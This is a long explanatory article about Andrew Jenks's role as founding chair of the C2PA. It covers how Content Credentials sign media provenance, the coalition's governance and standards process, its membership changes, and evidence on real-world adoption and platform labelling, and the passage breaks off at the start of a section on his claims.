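# Andrew Jenks and the founding and leadership of the C2PA

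## What is the C2PA, and what part did Andrew Jenks play in founding it?

Andrew Jenks is a Microsoft engineering manager who became the first chair of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that six organisations formed in February 2021. The C2PA writes the open technical standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. The records are usually embedded in the photo, video, audio file or document itself. A viewer can use them to find out, for example, which device or program made a picture and which edits followed.

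When the coalition began, Jenks led Azure Media Security, a team in Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft's *Andrew Jenks*, a first-person staff profile, describes the team's job as making sure that media travels safely and as its owner intends. Much of that work was copy protection. Jenks directed PlayReady, the digital rights management system that more than a thousand streaming services use, and represented Microsoft as a director in the industry bodies behind the Blu-ray disc and its copy protection. Provenance work had a different purpose, since Content Credentials do not lock media, but it also involved secret keys, certificates, and committees of competitors who have to agree on a format. By spring 2025 his title was director of media provenance, according to the trade magazine Technology Record (2025).

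### How a Content Credential works

A Content Credential starts as a set of assertions, each a statement about the file, such as the camera model or an edit. The standard defines 20 common assertions and requires two of them, as the C2PA (2025) explains in its answers to critics. One lists actions such as "created", "edited" or "published". The other, the hard binding, ties the record to one file with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from the file's bytes and that changes if even a single pixel does.

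The program then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that outsiders don't have. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the assertions, claim and signature together a manifest. Changing an assertion later invalidates the signature, and if someone changes the picture, it no longer matches the hash.

To check the file, a viewing application recomputes the hash and tests the signature against the signer's certificate. Anybody can make a key and sign a manifest declaring that a fake came from a camera, so the application also checks the signer against a trust list of certificate issuers whose signatures it should accept. Web browsers decide which sites to treat as secure in much the same way. *Content Credentials & the C2PA* (Parsons and Rosenthol, 2024) calls a manifest "well-formed" if all its hashes are in order and "valid"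 only if the signer is also on one of the checker's trust lists, though neither term means that the picture is truthful.

A press photographer might cover a demonstration with a camera that supports the standard and signs each image when it is taken, as cameras with Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* do. The first manifest would therefore hold the action "created", some details of the device and a hash of the unedited image.

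In the newsroom an editor crops the photograph in Photoshop, which also writes Content Credentials. The crop changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer fits it. The standard gets round this by having the editing program check the camera's manifest first and record the result. The program then writes a second manifest, which lists the original photograph as an "ingredient", the crop as an action, and a hash of the new version. The camera's manifest stays in the file behind the new one. There is a catch, which the C2PA admits in its explainer: the original image is no longer there, so nobody further along can test the camera's hash again. They have to rely on the editing program's record that it did. (Had the editor cropped the picture in software that ignores Content Credentials, the history would simply have a gap, and the next program to sign would be vouching for the crop without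 describing it.)

Next the editor has an AI tool fill in a patch of sky. The program logs another action, and a field named digitalSourceType marks it as the work of AI. The newspaper's publishing system then records a "published" action and signs again. This signature identifies the software, so a publisher that wants its own name in the record adds a separate identity assertion, as the IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, advises its members to do. A reader who opens the picture on the newspaper's site can now trace its history back to the camera, including the AI edit to the sky.

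Then the newspaper posts the picture on a social platform, which makes a smaller copy and removes the metadata. Someone who sees that copy learns nothing about the camera, the crop or the AI sky. Nothing warns them that the manifest is missing, because a file that has lost its manifest looks like a file that never had one. As an optional precaution, the newspaper can keep a duplicate of the manifest online and add an invisible watermark to the picture that links to it. It can also choose to register a fingerprint, a code based on how the picture looks, which tolerates small changes. Fingerprints match only approximately, and the C2PA recommends that a person review any matches.

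### The question from Davos and Microsoft's prototype

Microsoft's involvement began with Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019, he and the director of a major news organisation watched deepfakes, AI-made videos of political leaders saying things they had never said. The director asked, "What can we do?", as Horvitz recalled in an account for Microsoft two years later, on the day the C2PA launched. After returning home, Horvitz sketched an answer that combined watermarks, strong security and a way to track the permitted changes to a file. He took it to four colleagues at Microsoft Research: Henrique Malvar, an expert in signal processing, Paul England, who had worked on security chips, and Cédric Fournet and Manuel Costa, who were building a shared ledger. They wanted a "glass-to-glass" system that could establish that the light reaching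 a camera's sensor matched the pixels on a viewer's screen, and give each file a pass or a fail.

Jenks became involved after those first whiteboard sessions. Horvitz credits him, the security researcher Jay Stokes and others with helping to turn the sketches into a system they named Authentication of Media via Provenance (AMP).

*AMP*, by England, Malvar and colleagues, set out the design in January 2020. The author list shows that Jenks worked on AMP, but not how much of the design was his. He is thirteenth of nineteen, but the names are alphabetical from the sixth onwards, and the alphabetical part also includes Costa, who was involved from the start.

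An AMP manifest looks much like today's. It held hashes of the media, a publisher's signature and pointers to the manifests of any source material. The main difference was that, in the version the team built for immediate use, nothing had to be stored in the media file. The publisher uploaded the manifest to a searchable database and entered its hash on a ledger, a register that a consortium of media organisations would run together and that none of them could secretly rewrite. When somebody played a video, a browser extension computed hashes of the stream chunk by chunk, searched the database for a matching manifest, and checked the publisher's signature and the ledger's receipt. If every check passed, a green tick appeared. The team demonstrated this on YouTube videos without YouTube having to change anything. They planned for a billion ledger entries a day, or about 11,600 a second, and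 measured at least 30,000 a second in every configuration they tried.

A manifest inside the file needs no lookup and goes wherever the file goes until a platform strips the metadata. Storing the manifest in a database instead protects it from stripping, but somebody has to keep the database running. The lookup also depends on hashes, which change whenever the file is resized or recompressed, so each altered copy needs its own entry or a watermark to fall back on.

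England and colleagues saw the database as an interim solution. They hoped manifests would eventually be embedded in the media itself, once file formats and browsers allowed it, and the C2PA took this approach. According to Parsons and Rosenthol, one of the standard's design goals is to permit cloud storage and ledgers but require neither. The online store that can recover the manifest stripped from the newspaper's photograph does much the same job as AMP's database, but it supplements embedded manifests.

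### Two efforts and one specification

Technology Record, in the feature for which it interviewed Jenks, traces Content Credentials back to AMP. That is Microsoft's side of the family.

AMP first became part of Project Origin, an alliance of Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times that dealt only with news. In *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing*, Aythora, Burke-Agüero and colleagues describe how Origin combined AMP with two other existing provenance projects, one at The New York Times and one shared by the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada. The groups had learned of each other largely through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum, particularly at a meeting it held in London in May 2019. Jenks is again a co-author, one of 25 listed alphabetically. Horvitz dates the start of Origin to 2020, while the C2PA's website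 gives 2019, perhaps because it counts from when the partners began to talk.

Adobe had taken a different approach to the problem. On 4 November 2019 it announced the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) with The New York Times and Twitter. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) is mostly about attribution, which would let creators put their names to their work and audiences see how much it had been modified. The plan also included teaching people to judge what they see online. A year later Adobe had a preview of an attribution tool ready for selected users of Photoshop and its portfolio site Behance. Adobe's *The Content Authenticity Initiative unveils content attribution tool within Photoshop and Behance* (2020) credited Microsoft, the BBC, CBC and the photo-verification company Truepic as collaborators. The CAI and Origin were not rivals, since The New York Times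 belonged to both and Microsoft was helping Adobe in the same year that it was building Origin.

Origin and Adobe's group each had half of a system. Origin tracked a story from the publisher to the screen and relied on the publisher's account of everything earlier. Adobe's group was working on the steps from the camera to the editor. With two formats, either the demonstration photograph's recorded history would have been cut off at the newsroom, or every browser and platform would have had to read both. Aythora and colleagues mention that talks about a single open standard were already under way.

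Those talks led to the C2PA, which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic announced on 22 February 2021 as a project of the Joint Development Foundation (JDF), a non-profit linked to the Linux Foundation. Arm and Intel brought in the chip industry, which mattered for signing content at the moment of capture. The New York Times, CBC/Radio-Canada and Twitter, which had helped to start the parent efforts, were not among the six.

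According to its founding press release (2021), the C2PA would develop the technical specifications, while the CAI and Origin would handle adoption, prototyping and education within their own communities. The split made sense. Engineers from competing companies can't settle a file format without rules on patents, copyright and antitrust, and the JDF exists to provide such rules ready-made. Persuading photographers or newsrooms to use the format is a different job, better done by people who already know them. Ownership probably mattered too, since the CAI was Adobe's and other software companies had reason to be wary of a format controlled by the maker of Photoshop.

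The two jobs have always overlapped somewhat. The C2PA describes its focus as exclusively technical but lists promoting global adoption among its tasks. Still, the division has lasted. The IPTC took over Project Origin in 2024 and continues its work with publishers, and the CAI still promotes the standard and builds free tools for it.

### Was Jenks a founder?

The best evidence of Jenks's part in founding the C2PA is the membership agreement that organisations sign when they join, which uses the Joint Development Foundation's template. It lists him as "Initial Chairperson" and prints his name as the signatory for the coalition. He is the only individual on its list of initial leaders, which also gives the six organisations as the first members of the Steering Committee, the governing body.

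The press release, by contrast, does not mention Jenks. It quotes Horvitz, as executive sponsor of Project Origin, together with Adobe's general counsel Dana Rao, the BBC's chief architect Jatin Aythora and Truepic's chief executive Jeffrey McGregor. Jenks's absence is weak evidence about his role, since companies quote their most senior people in press releases, and Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer while Jenks headed a security team. In his own essay that day, Horvitz credits Jenks by name for AMP and reports that the leads of Origin and the CAI had come together to set up the C2PA, but he does not name those leads.

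Jenks's staff profile describes him as chair and as heavily involved in both parent efforts, but it doesn't call him a founder. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* credits Microsoft, the company, with co-founding the C2PA. That seems formally right, because the founders were six organisations rather than individuals. Horvitz started Microsoft's work on media provenance. Jenks helped design the prototype, co-wrote the Origin paper and chaired the C2PA from the beginning, so "founding chair" is an accurate description of his role.

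"Co-founder" might also turn out to be fair. Someone had to get a chip designer, a broadcaster and two large software companies to sign the same agreement. The first chair is an obvious candidate, but none of these documents names the people who did it.

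## How is the coalition governed, and how does a draft become a standard?

The Joint Development Foundation (JDF) membership agreement that names Jenks as first chair also contains the C2PA's charter. The agreement sets out who may join, who votes and what has to happen before a specification becomes official. The C2PA is a legal "series" within a JDF company, not a separate company. The JDF mostly leaves it alone, but checks that it behaves as part of a non-profit should.

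### Members, money and votes

Organisations join at one of three levels. In mid-2025, Steering Members paid $27,000 a year, General Members paid $5,000, and Contributors paid nothing. Steering and General Members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which charges its own dues. The Linux Foundation also holds the C2PA's money and spends it as the Steering Committee directs. It keeps 9% of the first million dollars each year for administration, and 6% of anything above that.

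The higher fee mainly buys control over the release of specifications. General Members can join every working group and vote on technical questions. Contributors can join only the groups that the Steering Committee opens to them, and they can't take part in formal votes to settle disagreements. Only Steering Members sit on the committee, which approves specifications, admits new members and directs the budget. Steering membership is by invitation, General membership is by application and the Contributor level is open to all, according to introductory slides from the C2PA. The committee can demote a Steering Member or expel any member by a three-quarters vote that excludes the member concerned.

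The chair's formal duties are largely administrative. The chair leads the Steering Committee, arranges its meetings and votes, manages the finances, proposes new working groups and tracks whether existing ones meet their goals. The chair also receives appeals against the committee's decisions, considers them with the committee and answers in writing. The chair has no fixed term, and the committee can choose a new one at any time. Each member organisation has one vote, so the chair gets no extra vote. Jenks's formal influence must have come mostly from deciding what the committee discussed and when.

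The committee tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, it votes, and a proposal needs the support of three-quarters of the Steering Members that attended at least half of the last four meetings. If all six founders qualify, five have to agree, so any two can block a proposal, whether they are Adobe and Microsoft or the BBC and Truepic. In general, the smallest group that can block is a quarter of the qualifying members, rounded down, plus one. That makes three out of ten, or four out of twelve, and no company can block alone once at least four qualify. An abstention has the same effect as a "no" because the three-quarters is a share of everyone who qualifies, but a member that stops coming to meetings is no longer counted.

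No public record shows how often the committee has needed to vote. The charter bars members from disclosing what they learn in meetings unless the committee or the working group agrees, which is probably one reason so little is known about how Jenks ran the meetings.

### The revised charter of October 2025

A later charter, dated 29 October 2025, gives the chair more discretion. It is included in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025). It needs some caution because the copy in circulation is on an unrelated website, no official copy seems to be online, and the tick marks that would show which options the C2PA chose are missing.

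The earlier charter did not define "consensus". The revised one defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition, "as determined by the Chairperson", and adds that it need not be unanimous. If two of the six founders oppose a proposal and keep objecting, the chair ought to conclude that there is no consensus and call a vote, which the two would win. If they object at first and then stop, the chair can declare consensus without a vote.

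The right to appeal has also become narrower. The earlier charter allowed appeals on any grounds, and the chair and the committee considered them together. Now only a Steering Member can appeal a committee decision, the appeal must concern a procedural error and be made within 30 days, and the chair alone resolves it. A member who thinks the chair wrongly declared consensus would therefore have to appeal to the chair. Working groups have a safer process because their appeals go to the Steering Committee. The committee could still replace a chair it distrusted, but without consensus that would also take a three-quarters vote.

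The revision also makes it easier to qualify for a vote. Members need only have joined one meeting, electronic ballot or consensus decision in the past three months, so those who rarely take part are more likely to count towards the total. The Steering fee rises to $35,000, while the General fee stays at $5,000.

Jenks can't have had much time to use the new powers, since the latest event listing with his title as chair is for one week after the revision.

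### From a proposal to a published specification

Two bodies have to approve a specification. The Technical Working Group, made up of members' engineers, writes it, and the Steering Committee decides whether to release it.

Suppose a broadcaster's engineer wanted the standard to cover live video, which has no finished file to hash during the broadcast. Under the rules of mid-2025, the engineer could submit a text to the working group, whose chair would label it a Pre-Draft, which implied no approval. If the group accepted the text, it became a Draft, and all further work had to build on that version. Once the group believed the Draft fulfilled its purpose, it changed the text's status to "Working Group Approved". The C2PA's chair then presented it to the Steering Committee and, if the committee agreed, published it with its licence terms.

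The October revision drops the Pre-Draft stage and adds a wait of at least 30 days between the working group's approval and the committee's. New explanatory examples and typo corrections can skip the wait.

Work on live video took at least sixteen months. The C2PA had a task force on it by August 2024, alongside others on text, watermarks and AI (C2PA, 2024), and live video entered the standard in January 2026. Taking part also requires a lot of staff time. In CSIS's *We Hold These Truths*, the transcript of a Washington think tank's event in spring 2023, Adobe's Andy Parsons estimated that attending every standards meeting could take more than 15 hours a week. At that rate, an engineer's time would soon cost a company more than its Steering fee.

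The process also has to deal with patents. A camera maker that adopts the standard doesn't want a bill from a fellow member whose patent covers part of it. The working group therefore uses the royalty-free terms of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that standardises web technology. Each participant agrees to license, at no charge, any patent claim that a product can't avoid infringing if it follows the specification. A participant can exclude a particular patent by giving written notice before the Steering Committee approves the text. Any published application or granted patent that the notice leaves out stays under the free licence.

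Under the mid-2025 charter, a company that quits is still bound by its promise for patents that bear on draft text from at least 45 days before it left. The revised charter gives companies 30 days from the working group's approval of a draft to hold patents back, which presumably explains the new wait before the committee's decision. It also bars a company from withholding its own patent on a feature it proposed, unless it withdraws the proposal within 30 days. These rules don't bind patent owners who never joined the working group, so those owners could still sue over a "royalty-free" standard.

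### Versions, and the removal of identity

The C2PA released a draft for public comment on 1 September 2021. Sources differ on the date of version 1.0. Speaking at CSIS, Jenks dated it to December 2021, while the C2PA's August 2024 slides list it as January 2022. The press release is dated 26 January 2022, but the web post containing it is dated 6 January. These dates would be consistent with a text that was ready in December and announced in January.

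According to Jenks, the first version focused on images and video, and later versions added audio and other file types. Version 1.3, which he expected a month after the CSIS event, introduced ways to describe how generative AI had made something.

Version 2.0 was a bigger break. Until then, information about the person or organisation behind a file had a place in the core standard. Version 2.0 removed both kinds of identity in January 2024, according to the IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn (2025). (An IPTC report on its Toronto summit of April 2026 puts the change in early 2025, which must be a slip, since the C2PA dated version 2.1 to 20 September 2024.)

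The newspaper in the photograph example therefore needs a separate identity assertion. According to the trade blog Kaptur, this assertion carries a second signature. Another body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), sets the rules for it.

A practical argument for the split is that vetting products is a much smaller job than vetting every photographer and publisher in the world. But Project Origin had set out to show readers which news organisation a story came from, and newsrooms now need two specifications to do that. Bruce MacCormack, who chairs the IPTC's provenance committee, said in Toronto that "C2PA alone is insufficient". Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification, newly released at the time of the summit, moves some way towards that view by recommending CAWG's method for identifying organisations, though it leaves identity outside the core.

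Leonard Rosenthol (2025) of Adobe announced version 2.2 in May 2025, with an explainer the group had rewritten after complaints and comments. Version 2.3 followed on 5 January 2026. According to the C2PA (2026), the additions include support for live video and plain text files, and more detail about edits such as resizing.

That makes at least eight numbered versions in a little over four years. Jenks defended the pace in *Transparency and Trust* (2024), a summary of his podcast interview with the media-software company Avid. He said the useful question about an image was which parts AI had changed, how, and at what stage of the work, and that the industry still lacked a vocabulary for answering it. He considered it out of date to ask whether AI had made the image. He added that the C2PA was doing its "level best to keep up".

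Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, reminded the Toronto audience that products built on early versions of the standard no longer work with up-to-date checking tools. This is likely to affect cameras most, because people keep them for years and seldom update them. Jenks was probably right that a standard frozen in 2022 would have been little use for describing AI edits, but frequent revision puts the manufacturers who adopted it first at a disadvantage.

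### The Conformance Program and the new trust list

A specification doesn't ensure that companies implement it properly. A careless manufacturer might leave a signing key where an attacker can copy it, and manifests forged with that key would look exactly like real ones. The working group's charter had always included a "trust framework" among its tasks, but for several years the C2PA relied on a stopgap, the Interim Trust List, to determine which signers its public checking website, Verify, showed as valid.

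The C2PA created its own trust list with version 2.0 and, according to its engineers, kept it internal at first. It now runs the list through the Conformance Program, whose design the governance consultant Scott Perry described in Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). The programme covers products that write or check Content Credentials, and the authorities that issue certificates. A camera maker, for example, must show that its product follows the specification and meets security requirements. If the camera passes, it goes on a public list and its maker can obtain certificates that trace back to the official trust list.

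The programme started with two security levels. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level, which requires stronger protection in the hardware. The IPTC (2025) dates the programme's launch to a summit in New York on 4 June 2025, and the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* also gives June. The C2PA has given the date as "late 2025", perhaps because it counts from when the programme was fully running.

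The C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on it work until they expire, and a file signed while its certificate was valid stays valid under the old rules. If the press photographer's camera signed the demonstration picture with an interim certificate in autumn 2025, the picture stays valid under those rules, but the camera will eventually need a new certificate from the official scheme. In the meantime, a picture can pass when checked against one list and fail against another. The IPTC's checking tool shows results for three lists side by side.

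The programme gives the C2PA the new role of deciding whose manifests a checking tool should accept if the tool follows the official list. Anyone can still download the specification and write a manifest.

### The unfinished route to ISO

The C2PA has also wanted a formal standards body to adopt its work. The charter mentions the W3C and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as candidates. The Steering Committee must approve any submission to either body, and the chair then coordinates it with the JDF.

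By August 2024 the C2PA had sent its text to the ISO committee for document file formats, under a fast-track procedure that leads straight to publication if the ballot succeeds. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* shows the resulting draft, ISO/DIS 22144, open for comment and voting by ISO's members in January 2025.

At least one reviewing body, an association of information scientists, voted against the draft. Its *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* (ASIS&T) attributes the "no" vote to out-of-date references to other standards, not to the design. The overall result of the ballot does not seem to be public. In July 2026 the German standards institute's entry, DIN's *Authenticity of information*, still listed only the January 2025 draft, and there is no sign of a published ISO standard. The C2PA has since released versions 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, so if ISO publishes the old draft unchanged,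 it will be some way behind the standard that products use.

### When did Jenks stop being chair?

Jenks was chair from the start and probably for almost five years. He appears as chair in the press release for version 1.0, which Mike Prorock forwarded to a W3C mailing list in January 2022, and again at CSIS in 2023 and on Avid's podcast in December 2024.

By December 2024, a profile by the broadcasting trade show IBC listed Microsoft's Andrew Jenks as both executive director and chair of the C2PA. The mid-2025 membership agreement names him as chairperson but gives the executive director's email address below his name, and the October revision has him sign as executive director. Neither charter defines the post of executive director, though both let the chair delegate duties. The simplest explanation is that he held both titles at once.

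The last known listing of Jenks, a Microsoft director, as chair was for an event that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had scheduled for 5 November 2025. According to ITIF's *Context Matters* (2025), the event took place on 5 March 2026, and Jenks is not among the speakers. On 24 March 2026, CEPIC's *Agenda for IPTC Media Provenance Summit now announced* (2026) named Dan Dzuban of Sony as acting chair, and in April the IPTC described him as the current chair. By 27 July, when the C2PA (2026) welcomed TikTok to the Steering Committee, the chair was Clement Wolf of Google.

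If ITIF's listing was up to date, Jenks left the chair between early November 2025 and late March 2026, and Dzuban held it before Wolf. No date for either handover seems to be public. At the end of July 2026, the C2PA's news page had entries going back to 2021 for new versions and new Steering Members, but none for a change of chair.

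## Who joined while Jenks was chair, and what does membership show?

Seven companies joined the Steering Committee while Jenks was chair, and he welcomed each in a press release. These welcomes make up a fair share of his public statements about the C2PA. Because press officers often draft such quotations, his welcomes are better evidence of what the coalition wanted from each company than of what Jenks thought.

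### Arrivals on the Steering Committee

Twitter was the first to join, on 13 May 2021, less than three months after the founding. It had belonged to Adobe's CAI from the start and had co-written that group's technical white paper. The six founders included no social network, a serious gap because pictures often lose their metadata when people post them. Jenks hoped Twitter's experience would "help validate that the solution we build will work at world-wide scale" (C2PA, 2021).

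Sony joined on 16 March 2022, two months after version 1.0 of the C2PA specification, becoming the first big camera maker on the steering committee. In the announcement, reprinted by CIO Influence as *Sony Corporation Joins C2PA as Steering Committee Member*, Jenks called the specification a "blueprint" and hoped Sony's expertise and reach would help spread it.

Nobody else joined for almost fifteen months. Then, on 5 June 2023, the committee admitted Publicis Groupe, its first advertising holding company, and Jenks welcomed the company's experience in branding and marketing. The C2PA (2023) now cited the rapid growth of AI, as well as misinformation, as a reason for the standard. Its announcements about Twitter and Sony hadn't mentioned AI.

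Four of the largest technology companies followed within seven months in 2024. Google joined on 8 February and brought YouTube with it, but it was still only "actively exploring" how to use Content Credentials in its own products, according to the C2PA (2024). Jenks called its membership "an important validation for the C2PA's approach". This was a fair claim, because Google already had SynthID, its own invisible watermark for AI-made media, and could have tried to rely on that alone.

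OpenAI joined on 7 May. It had begun signing images from its DALL·E 3 model earlier that year and planned to sign videos from Sora, its video generator. Jenks described the company as a long-time supporter (C2PA, 2024).

Meta joined on 5 September. It already used Content Credentials to help decide which images to label as AI-made on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Jenks made his boldest claim about uptake in the C2PA's announcement (2024), saying that Content Credentials were "reaching a tipping point of adoption". Amazon joined a week later and promised to sign images from its Titan generator. The C2PA (2024) added that Amazon was working on support in MediaConvert, a service that converts video files for broadcasters. Jenks singled out tools that reach news organisations, and conversion is one step where a manifest can get lost.

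TikTok, the eighth company to join after the founding, moved up from General Member after Jenks left the chair. The C2PA announced the move on 27 July 2026, but TikTok had announced its new seat on 10 July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

In late November 2026, C2PA's *Membership* listed the committee's eleven members as Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Seven of them offer tools that generate images or video with AI. The BBC is the only news organisation, and Sony is the only maker of dedicated cameras. If all eleven qualify to vote, a proposal needs nine votes, so the seven AI companies can't pass one by themselves, but any three of them can block it.

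*If Big Tech cared about fighting AI slop*, Digitpatrox's repost of an early 2026 article from The Verge, describes a conflict of interest here, in which a company that earns money from synthetic media has little to gain from marking it clearly. That seems right, but the same companies run the generators and many of the platforms, so a coalition without them could do little more than write a specification.

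### Departures

The C2PA's *News* page records when members join the committee but not when they leave, so finding departures means comparing the member lists in successive press releases. Arm and Twitter were both on the committee when Sony joined in March 2022, but neither is among the members named in June 2023 or in any of the four 2024 announcements. They must have left between March 2022 and June 2023.

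Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, during that period. According to the Verge article, the company withdrew after the purchase, and Adobe's Andy Parsons confirmed in early 2026 that X (formerly Twitter) was not involved. The article also wrongly calls Twitter a founder of the C2PA. The timing suggests that the change of owner ended Twitter's participation, but neither X nor the C2PA seems to have published a reason.

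The November 2026 member list includes a Contributor named only "X". This could be the social network, returned at the free membership level, or an unrelated organisation. The social network has been working on its own labels. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a test in which automated detection flags a post and the label explains how its creator used AI. Creators can dispute the result, and may need to because detectors make mistakes.

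Arm and Intel, the two chip companies that helped found the C2PA, have both left its committee, again without a public explanation. Arm is now a General Member. Intel was still on the committee in September 2024 and is now a Contributor.

### Who makes cameras and phones that sign?

Camera makers are a better test than most members, because a buyer can check whether a company's product signs anything. The table combines the November 2026 member list with descriptions of the products in Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members* (2025), PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), Women's Agenda's *Phones could soon prove photos are real* and the Verge article.

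| Company | C2PA membership | Products that sign files |
|---|---|---|
| Leica | General | Cameras, beginning with the M11-P in 2023 |
| Sony | Steering | Some cameras, and a camcorder announced in 2025 |
| Nikon | General | Some cameras |
| Canon | General | Some cameras |
| Fujifilm | General | Some cameras |
| Samsung | General | Galaxy S25 phones, at first only for pictures edited with AI |
| Google | Steering | Pixel phones, since 2025 |
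| Apple | Not a member | None known to use Content Credentials; it has its own system |

Every company in the table except Apple therefore both belongs to the C2PA and makes products that sign content. Camera makers have mostly limited support to new models, though, and a Leica spokesperson told The Verge that people will have to judge pictures from older cameras by context, reputation and editorial responsibility.

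Panasonic joined the CAI in April 2025 and is not on the C2PA's membership list, although PetaPixel reported that June that the company had joined the standard's governing body.

Samsung's choice was odd. If the press photographer in the earlier example had used a Galaxy S25, the phone would have attached no manifest to the untouched picture of the demonstration, but would have added one once the sky was filled in with AI. PetaPixel called this backward and argued that phones and cameras should sign real photographs, so that people learn to distrust pictures without a signature. This would work only if nearly every camera signed its pictures and nearly every website kept the signatures. Until then, people who distrust unsigned pictures will distrust most real ones.

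Camera makers told PetaPixel that progress was slow because they were waiting for publishers to start using Content Credentials, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support them. Belonging to the same coalition had evidently not led either side to go first.

### Apple's Reference Image

Apple launched a rival approach with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. When the owner turns on the new Reference mode, the main camera's sensor signs the data it captures. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers then develop this data into a reference picture that, according to Apple (2026), nobody can alter. The Photos app shows the reference next to the ordinary photo so that the viewer can compare the two.

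With Content Credentials, people usually have to trust the editing program's record of the original. Apple keeps the original and lets people look for the edits themselves. A reader could compare the photographer's sky with the real one, but this would help less with a change too subtle to see.

Apple isn't a C2PA member, and its description of the feature mentions neither the coalition nor Content Credentials. Before the launch, Women's Agenda called the technology "similar though distinct", which still seems accurate. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* raised the worry that Apple's check would not work with anyone else's. So far Apple has offered other developers a way to display reference images only on iPhones, iPads and Macs, which excludes people reading a newspaper on an Android phone. Apple also promised support later in 2026 for SynthID, a technology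 from Steering Member Google, but it isn't using the standard that the C2PA's Steering Committee approves.

### 250, 500, 5,000 or 6,000 members?

In spring 2025 Jenks told Technology Record that the C2PA had grown from a handful of members to "over 250". He was counting organisations that had joined the C2PA itself, at any of its three levels. By late November 2026 the member list had almost 500 names, roughly double his figure. About nine in ten members are Contributors, including The New York Times, CBC/Radio-Canada, Bank of America and Pyrmont Brewery.

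The membership figures in the thousands come from the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which counts members differently from the C2PA. CAI membership is free and open to anyone, including individuals. The CAI reached 4,000 members in late 2024 and 5,000 eight months later.

The C2PA's figure of 6,000 is harder to defend. In a version of its fifth-anniversary announcement last revised on 13 February 2026, the C2PA credited "thousands" of companies and organisations with implementing Content Credentials and contributing to their development. Ten days later it had changed this to more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" with live applications of the standard. The C2PA can't have had close to 6,000 members, but the CAI would have by then if it had kept growing at the same rate, so the new figure is probably the CAI's membership or something near it. If so, the claim about live applications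 can hardly be true, since a photographer can join the CAI by filling in a form.

### What platforms do with the credentials

Even an accurate member count would be a poor measure of how much Content Credentials are used. Members don't have to sign files or show credentials, and companies can do either without joining. Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of the web, is not on the C2PA's member list, but it began letting its customers preserve Content Credentials in February 2025.

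Some of the best evidence on how social platforms label AI content comes from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Over three weeks, its reporters posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly missed material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool. Pinterest did best, correctly labelling 55% of images. It is also the only one of the five with no tie to the Steering Committee (LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft), and it isn't on the C2PA's member list.

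The audit tested AI labels in general, so some misses were not failures to read a Content Credential. The IPTC explains some of the gaps in its discussion of a study that Indicator published in March 2026. Meta's generator marked its pictures with an ordinary metadata field rather than a C2PA manifest. Instagram recognised some of these pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google, both Steering Members, used C2PA manifests, but Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's. Pinterest evidently could not treat the two companies' manifests alike, even though both followed the same standard.

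Sora is a clearer example because OpenAI put Content Credentials in every video. A reporter for The Verge who had covered the subject for three years took weeks to notice them, and saw no AI label on any of the Sora videos that people had reposted to X, Instagram and TikTok. One of them, in which a man catches a baby falling from a window, had almost two million views on TikTok. Reposting may have removed the credentials before TikTok could read them, but either way they didn't inform viewers. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* found that only one of the eight told users the video wasn't real.

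Parsons conceded to Indicator that display was "inconsistent", and said that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes. Make Influence, a marketing site and so not the strongest source, reports that most large platforms use the manifest to choose a label and then strip it from the file. A platform that did this could label the newspaper's photograph because of its AI sky and discard the evidence that the rest came from a camera. Something similar has already happened to photographers on Instagram, which put "Made by AI" labels on real photographs. Meta later changed the wording to "AI info" and made the label harder to spot.

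When TikTok joined the committee, the C2PA reported that the company had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, using a mixture of Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, creator education and labelling tools. The figure isn't broken down by method, so Content Credentials could account for most of the labelling or very little of it.

Outside social media, the IPTC has been checking images from websites, mostly those of news organisations. By July 2026 it had found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the fifteen were on the IPTC's own site. Jenks had spoken of a tipping point almost two years earlier, and the standard was meant partly for news publishers. The signatures came from OpenAI, the IPTC, Adobe and Canva. None came from a camera maker, although an Adobe signature can sit on top of a camera's, as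 it would in the newspaper's photograph.

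## What did Jenks say the standard could do, and does the evidence bear him out?

Jenks began with a modest claim. In July 2021 he told TechRepublic that he hoped provenance could be "a small building block to help rebuild trust and credibility", according to secuitnews' repost of the article, *Deepfakes* (2021).

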